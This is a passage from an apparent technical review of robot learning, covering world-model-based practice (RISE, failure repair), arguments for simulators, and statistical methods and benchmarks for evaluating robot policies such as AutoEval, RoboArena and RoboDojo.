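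The comparison with the two methods that practised on the real robot is weak. One of them, DSRL, had only 80 episodes to learn from, according to an appendix in the preprint *RISE* (2026). RISE itself used 2,286 to 3,063 real demonstrations and 507 to 610 real rollouts per task.

Unlike VLAW, RISE never corrects its world model during practice. Both models stay frozen while the policy trains, so the policy could learn to exploit their mistakes. Mixing in real recordings seems to limit this. Success on the brick task was 50% when real recordings made up 60% of the training data and 5% when they made up 10%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy forgetting what it had learned from real data. But exploiting the world model's errors would produce the same pattern, so the experiment doesn't establish which one caused the drop.

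Unlike VLAW, the paper does not count false successes. Yang and colleagues measured the quality of the generated images and how closely their motion matched real video. After both models had trained on the same tasks, their dynamics model had about half the motion error of the generator it came from. These measures show whether the arm moves as commanded, but a prediction can get the arm right and still show a brick in a gripper that should be empty. The most relevant evidence is a test without temporal-difference learning, the part of the value model's training that uses failures. Success on the brick task fell from 70% to 35%, although the size of that drop is uncertain with 20 trials.

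Avoiding robot time also requires a lot of computing. Fitting the two models to the task data took about 770 GPU-hours, in addition to roughly 2,700 for the dynamics model's general training.

### Repairing failed episodes with models from human video

Both systems get new actions by running the policy, but the policy tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead go back to a failed episode and work out what the robot should have done.

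Suppose the gripper closes just short of a sock. The method first searches the successful episodes for a moment with a similar value and a similar image, much as CEL does. Copying the successful action exactly may not work, because the sock lies in a slightly different place. The method therefore blends the two situations while the flow-matching policy generates an action chunk. If f is the policy's predicted direction from noise towards a chunk, the robot's new action follows

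f(failed moment) + w × [f(successful moment) − f(failed moment)],

with w drawn at random between 0.1 and 1. Different values of w and different noise give a range of candidates. A dynamics model predicts the result of each one, a value model scores the results, and the best candidate replaces the original action in the training data. If no stored success is similar enough, the method leaves the failure alone.

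The policy, dynamics model and value model were first trained on about a million video samples of people handling objects. So that this training can transfer to a robot, the models describe an action by the wrist's position and how far the hand is closed, which also works for a gripper. The dynamics model predicts image features and the paths of points in the scene rather than complete images.

People in such videos rarely fail, which could again make the predictions too optimistic. A robot therefore recorded about 400 practice episodes in three hours without an operator, and more than a quarter of them failed. Average success on five tasks was 85.3% with this stage and 65.3% without it.

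Each task then needed only 25 demonstrations and two rounds of 20 real attempts. Average success rose from 40.0% to 81.0% across seven tasks on two kinds of robot. People reset the scenes and labelled the outcomes but did not correct the robot.

Chen and colleagues also tested the corrections directly by recreating 30 failed situations on the robot. They tried three candidate corrections in each situation, returning control to the original policy after each correction. The highest-rated candidate led to success in 19 of the 30 situations, the middle one in 10 and the lowest-rated in one. The ranking is clearly informative, but more than a third of the highest-rated corrections still failed.

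Scoring the candidate corrections matters more than supplying them. When the team picked corrections at random from the same candidates, final success on the five tasks fell from 85.3% to 52.0%. Training without any corrections gave 62.7%, so bad corrections may be worse than none, although the difference between 52.0% and 62.7% could be chance.

Some failures can't be repaired, for example because an object has fallen out of reach. The team examined 37 failed episodes and found eight that couldn't be repaired. The method wrongly produced training examples from three of those eight, and these examples made up about 7% of all the corrections. Larger mistakes were also harder to repair than small ones because fewer successes resembled them.

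Chen and colleagues compared their method with RISE by using their own dynamics and value models to generate RISE-style rollouts from the same real data. The resulting policies averaged 70.7%, compared with 85.3% with repaired failures. This favours repair when real data is scarce. RISE's own experiments had about a hundred times as many demonstrations per task, so its policy probably had more good actions to choose from.

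### Vedder's case for conventional simulators

Kyle Vedder's essay *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* argues that robots will learn mainly by imitation on a huge scale, followed by reinforcement learning in conventional simulators. These simulators calculate motion from programmed physics instead of predicting it from video.

Vedder argues from the history of language models. These models first imitated text from the web, then examples that companies paid people to write. They still gave confident wrong answers, and became much more reliable only with reinforcement learning, which now takes up most of their training. Vedder thinks robot learning is still in the imitation stages. GPT-6 Astra, which trained on first-person human video and teleoperation data, can already control robots on basic tasks without further training. But copying alone won't make robots reliable,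 and people can't correct a robot by hand on every new task. Vedder therefore has "a high degree of confidence" in reproducing real scenes in a simulator, training there and then returning to the real robot.

The difficulties of the systems described so far strengthen the case for simulation. A simulator can run thousands of attempts at once and reset them instantly. It records where every object is, so a program can often check success exactly, and the policy then has no learned reward model to exploit. It can also return to the moment before a failure as often as necessary, whereas Chen and colleagues had to recreate the scene by hand for each of their 90 tests. A physics simulator also doesn't predict that a grasp will succeed just because most recorded grasps did.

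Building simulations used to take a lot of skilled work, but companies are trying to automate it. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) announced that the company had taken over SceniX, whose software turns one real task into many adjustable simulated versions. World Labs sells this approach, so the announcement is evidence of investment rather than results.

The main objection is that simulated physics is never quite right. Stanford's *11. Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, defines the sim-to-real gap as the difference between the simulated and real results of the same action. Reinforcement learning can exploit this difference just as it exploits a faulty reward. This is mostly not a problem for language models, because a program that passes its tests during training runs on the same kind of computer afterwards. A simulated towel only approximates a real one,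 so Vedder's analogy is weakest at its most important step.

So far the results depend on the kind of task. HIL-SERL, RECAP and LWD have all produced strong results in handling objects by training on real robots, some of them with cloth, liquids and tightly fitting parts. Simulators already work well for stiff objects with simple movements. Luo and colleagues' drawer-opening policies, for example, were trained in simulation and then ran on a real arm. Paxton (2026), in *Ep#101* of the RoboPapers podcast, says that reinforcement learning has greatly improved whole-body control in humanoid robots but has not yet produced strong results in handling objects, because those tasks are hard to simulate accurately. That is too pessimistic about both training on real robots and simulating stiff objects with simple movements.

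Neither VLAW nor RISE compared its learned model with a conventional simulator. A fair test would give both approaches the same task and the same budget for people, robots and computing. If Vedder is right, robots would need far less real practice, but engineers would still need real recordings to build the simulations and real trials to test the policies.

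## AutoEval and RoboArena: measuring whether a new policy is better

Each round of data collection produces a new policy that may be worse than the old one. In the CEL experiments, the smallest fleets ended with a worse policy than they started with. Researchers therefore need to test each new policy before deploying it, because it will collect the next round's data. The tests also show which failures people should label next and when further practice has stopped helping. But good tests are slow, and many comparisons rest on only 10 to 20 attempts per policy. Two projects from 2025 tried to make testing easier. AutoEval lets robots run the tests themselves, and RoboArena spreads the work over many laboratories.

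### Why stored data can't settle it

After offline reinforcement learning, the critic's predicted value is an unreliable way to compare policies, because training has already pushed the policy towards the critic's mistakes. Scoring policies by this value on stored episodes would be the easiest test, since no robot has to move, but in the earlier example of the crooked grip it would rank a policy that succeeds half the time above one that succeeds nine times in ten.

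A cloned policy has no critic, so developers often measure how far its actions differ from those in demonstrations it hasn't seen. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya et al., 2025) compared this error with results on a real arm. A policy called Open π0 succeeded in 126 of 250 trials, yet its error was about ten times that of a policy that failed all 250. One possible reason is that averaging the demonstrators' actions lowers the error, even where the average would steer the robot into an obstacle.

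Within a single training run, the error is more informative, but it doesn't show how much a policy has improved. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, tested an early and a late version of a towel-folding policy. The error fell by only 16%, while the success rate rose from 56% to 92%.

### What ten or a hundred trials can show

Suppose a policy succeeds in a share p̂ of n independent trials. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate:

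[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Over many experiments, about 95% of such intervals contain the true rate. The table applies the formula to three results from earlier sections.

| Result | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's stacking policy, normal condition (2019) | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| RISE packing a backpack | 17 of 20 | 64–95% |
| CEL packing a phone box | 118 of 120 | 94–99.5% |

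These intervals account for chance variation between individual trials, but not for variation between training runs or for a test robot that happens to suit the policy.

Comparing two policies takes more trials, because both results are uncertain. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of trials each policy needs is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate. For success rates of 80% and 90%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01 ≈ 196 trials per policy, or nearly 400 in total. If each trial took two and a half minutes, as packing a phone box does, the trials would take about 16 hours, not counting resets. With only 20 trials per policy, the worse policy would match or beat the better one in a quarter of experiments.

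Testing also gets harder as the policy improves. Detecting an improvement in success rate from 60% to 90% takes about 30 trials per policy, but detecting one from 90% to 95% takes about 430. A team can therefore spend an afternoon confirming the large gain from the first round of practice and still be unable to tell whether the third round helped.

### Stopping a test early

An ordinary statistical test produces more false alarms if the team watches the results come in and stops once one policy is clearly ahead. If the two policies are equally good, checking for a significant difference at ten evenly spaced points raises the chance of finding one from 5% to about 19%.

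Sequential tests account for the repeated checks. In STEP, Snyder and colleagues' version, the team first chooses a maximum number of trials and a total false-alarm risk, such as 5%. STEP spreads that risk evenly across the trials, so with a maximum of 50 trials per policy, each trial adds 0.1%. Before testing starts, a computer works out which pairs of success counts are lopsided enough to justify stopping after one trial each, two trials each, and so on. The team then only has to compare its running totals with this list.

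For the two towel-folding policies, STEP would have stopped after 19 of the 50 trials per policy. It saved far fewer trials when the policies had similar success rates. OpenVLA put a carrot on a plate in 76% of 100 trials and Octo in 68%, and STEP reached no decision on which was better. Octo's success rate was 59% when the scene contained extra objects, and STEP also reached no decision on whether they had made it worse. Snyder and colleagues estimate that detecting differences of this size would require allowing up to about 500 trials per policy.

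### Choosing among dozens of candidates

Offline training also makes evaluation harder, because a team can train dozens of policies on one archive without using the robot. Suppose it tests 20 of them ten times each and keeps the best. If all 20 really succeed 60% of the time, the winner will still score about 87% on average, by luck. The team needs fresh trials of the winner to get an unbiased estimate of its success rate, and a better way to allocate the first 200 trials.

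*Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) combines offline estimates with a small number of robot trials. It first estimates each policy's value by fitting a new Q-function for each policy to the archive. This avoids reusing the critic that the policy was trained to score well on, but the new Q-function must still extrapolate to actions missing from the archive.

The method then assumes that policies which act alike perform alike. It shows two policies the same recorded situations and takes the average difference between their actions, d. The assumed correlation between their values is exp(−d/l), where l is a constant fitted to the data. A trial of one policy therefore also changes the estimates for similar policies. The next policy to test is the one with the highest

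m + √(βv),

where m is the current estimate of its value, v is the variance of that estimate and β controls how much uncertainty counts in a policy's favour. With β = 1, a policy at 0.65 ± 0.10 gets a trial before one at 0.70 ± 0.02, because it has more chance of turning out to be the best.

On simulated arm tasks with 200 candidate policies, the method more than halved the gap between the chosen policy and the best one within 100 episodes, fewer than one per candidate. The gain was smaller on a real robot that stacked oddly shaped objects, where the policy chosen from offline estimates alone was already close to the best. The method improved on that choice within 200 tests of five stacking attempts each, which could mean nearly 1,000 attempts.

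In a second experiment, which used the robot less, Konyushkova and colleagues had 69 versions of their best policy, saved at different points in its training. Their method picked five to test, and all five scored between 1.6% and 5% higher than the version the team had been using.

### AutoEval: robots that test policies by themselves

In an ordinary test, a person stays beside the robot to judge each attempt and put the objects back. Zhou and colleagues automated both jobs with learned models. A vision-language model, fine-tuned on about 1,000 images, judges each attempt by answering a question such as whether the drawer is open. A second policy, trained on 50 to 100 demonstrations, undoes the task after each attempt. The team used these models only once each was right more than 95% of the time. If resets keep failing, the system messages a person on call.

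Setting up a new task takes up to three hours of human work. In one 24-hour run, a robot made about 850 attempts at opening and closing a drawer, and people had to step in three times.

To check the results, the team also ran human-led tests of six policies on five tasks, with 50 trials of each policy on each task. The average correlation between the two sets of results was 0.942, where 1 is perfect agreement. The success counts differed by no more than two in 26 of the 30 combinations, although ten of those were easy cases in which both counts were zero. Adding up the five tasks gives these totals out of 250:

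| Policy | AutoEval | Human-led test |
|---|---|---|
| Open π0 | 141 | 126 |
| MiniVLA | 128 | 127 |
| OpenVLA | 100 | 99 |
| SuSIE | 28 | 25 |
| Octo | 10 | 2 |
| SuSIE-LL | 1 | 0 |

AutoEval overcounted successes for every policy. The errors are small compared with the differences between good and bad policies, but they matter when comparing the best policies. AutoEval ranks Open π0 above MiniVLA, while the two tie in the human-led test. Most of Open π0's lead comes from a cloth-folding task, where AutoEval counted 12 successes for it and people counted three.

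Of 50 closely examined attempts to put a toy eggplant in a sink, three were false successes, all linked to failed resets. Presumably the eggplant was still in the sink when the next attempt began. The arm's motors also overheated after about eight hours of continuous work, and the measured success rate fell although the policy had not changed. A team that tested its old policy in the morning and its new one in the evening could have rejected a good update. The robots now rest for 20 minutes every six hours, and alternating the two policies would also make the comparison fairer.

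A physics simulator would avoid hot motors, but it was much less reliable in the same study. Open π0 put the eggplant in a basket in 45 of 50 simulated trials and 7 of 50 real ones. It put the eggplant in the sink in 6 simulated trials and 47 real ones.

### RoboArena: blind comparisons in many laboratories

AutoEval repeats a few tasks in fixed scenes, so it can't show how a general policy copes elsewhere. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, let evaluators at seven institutions choose their own scenes and tasks. All of them used the same type of robot arm, the one behind the DROID dataset. A comparison has four steps:

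1. A central server picks two policies at random and hides their names.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction.
3. The robot tries the task with one policy and then the other, from starting positions that the evaluator matches closely.
4. The evaluator gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, says which policy was better and explains why.

Evaluators regularly gave two attempts the same progress score but preferred one, for example because the robot moved faster.

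The simplest way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of video clips, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings. That ignores the task, and a very easy or very hard task reveals little about either policy. Atreya and colleagues therefore assumed several hidden types of task and modelled the chance that evaluators prefer policy A to policy B as

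P(A preferred) = Σₜ νₜ × σ(θ_A + ψ_A,ₜ − τₜ) × [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,ₜ − τₜ)].

Here θ is a policy's general ability, τₜ is the difficulty of task type t, ψ is a policy's particular strength or weakness at that type, and νₜ is the share of tasks of that type. The function σ converts its input into a probability. Each term is roughly the chance that A succeeds at a task of that type and B does not. On an easy type, where A succeeds 95% of the time and B 90%, A alone succeeds in 9.5% of comparisons. On a harder type, with rates of 70% and 50%, A alone succeeds in 35%. The researchers choose the number of types, and an algorithm infers the rest from the preferences, without anyone labeling the types.

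The first study covered seven policies and 612 comparisons. After each comparison, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The reference ranking ordered the policies by their average progress scores across these attempts. RoboArena's rankings were closer to this reference than those from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

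That result somewhat favors RoboArena. The reference ranking used the same scenes and tasks as RoboArena's comparisons, and two of every seven attempts behind it came from those comparisons. The conventional test was judged on how well it predicted results on tasks it didn't include. Still, a general policy has to work in varied scenes, and 17 fixed tasks cover few of them.

Because evaluators are free to vary scenes and tasks, RoboArena can't easily isolate the effect of a single change, such as a different camera angle. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a benchmark released in November, raises this objection and also criticizes RoboArena for using only one type of robot. One of RoboColosseum's tracks keeps the blind comparisons but runs more trials on pairs of policies whose ranking is uncertain.

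### RoboArena in 2026

RoboArena has grown quickly. A public copy of its data from July 2026 contains 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 attempts, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). In June, the maintainers reported "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" and changed their procedures (Pertsch, *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, 2026). The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* says that some teams volunteered to evaluate policies but often left assigned evaluations unfinished. Neither account names the teams.

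Unfinished evaluations can distort a ranking if evaluators tend to abandon those going badly for a policy they favour. A policy that wins half its comparisons would appear to win 62.5% if 40% of its losses went unrecorded. Hiding the policies' names may not prevent this, because developers run their policies on their own servers and earn test credits by evaluating other policies, so a developer could notice when its own server was in use. The leaderboard now marks policies with few comparisons.

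Even honest results can be too close to show which policy is better. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reports that Spirit AI's model took first place with 1,924 points, ahead of an Nvidia model with 1,881. If the points work like chess ratings, a 43-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons. Confirming such a lead would take around 500 direct comparisons between the two models.

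### Separating the training judge from the test judge

A reward model is a poor judge of a policy that trained on its scores, because training seeks out the behaviour it overrates. The drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how large the error could be. If Robometer's success test kept accepting 73% of real successes and 89% of wrong-drawer attempts after training, it would measure an improvement of

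0.73 × 10.2 + 0.89 × 10.9 ≈ 17.1 points,

where 10.2 and 10.9 are the true increases in the two outcomes. More than half of the measured improvement would come from opening the wrong drawer. A different reward model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and RoboReward overrated the wrong drawer too.

The same caution applies to tests inside a learned world model. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a world model that replayed RoboArena's tests from their first camera images, with GPT-4o as the judge. The results for eight policies correlated with the real leaderboard at 0.989, and the tests took only 100 GPU-hours. *AnyRank* (2026) reports a less encouraging test of another world model, Ctrl-World, on seven RoboArena policies. The overall correlation was high, but mainly because one policy was much worse than the others, and the simulated results were a poor guide to the order of the remaining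 six. Neither test covers policies that have practised inside the world model used to test them, as they would in a system like VLAW or RISE. Such policies could have learned to exploit the model's errors.

Human judges who don't know which policy they are watching remain the best protection, and they don't have to watch everything. Suppose an automatic judge accepts 300 of 1,000 attempts. People check a random 100 of the accepted attempts and find 85 real successes, then check 100 of the rejected ones and find two. The corrected success rate is

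0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.02 ≈ 27%.

This takes 200 human judgements instead of 1,000, but gives a wider confidence interval. People have to draw a new sample for each policy, because a judge that is accurate for one policy may be inaccurate for another, as AutoEval was for Open π0 on the cloth task.

The test should also use robots that collected none of the training data, as the CEL team did. Otherwise a policy can score well by adapting to the quirks of one arm or camera. Starting positions need to be the same for every policy, or one policy may get easier scenes.

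*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in July, includes several of these protections. Its real-world part has 18 tasks on three types of two-armed robot. Before each trial, the operator lays a transparent image of the planned scene over the live camera view and moves the objects until they match. Three people score the recording independently without knowing which policy it shows. Because developers could tune a policy to the published layouts, the organisers also test it on hidden ones. They publish the videos along with the scores so that outsiders can see the failures and dispute a judgement.

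Fixed scenes make a comparison fair but can hide how fragile a policy is. In RoboDojo's simulated tasks, the policy with the best overall score got 22.0 out of 100 in standard scenes and 1.6 after changes to the background, lighting, clutter and objects.

The best of the ten policies tested on the real robots was π0.5, the VLA that LWD started from. It succeeded in 12.8% of 180 trials and the runner-up in 7.2%, a difference that could be due to chance, while expert teleoperators succeeded every time.

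All ten policies had learned the tasks by imitation, from 100 demonstrations each, and none had practised them in a closed loop. RoboDojo's results therefore neither contradict nor confirm the success rates above 90% that RECAP and CEL achieved on their own tasks. Those rates still come from the developers' own tests. To get a verified place on RoboDojo's leaderboard, a team has to release its trained model and code, which a company selling robot policies may not want to do.
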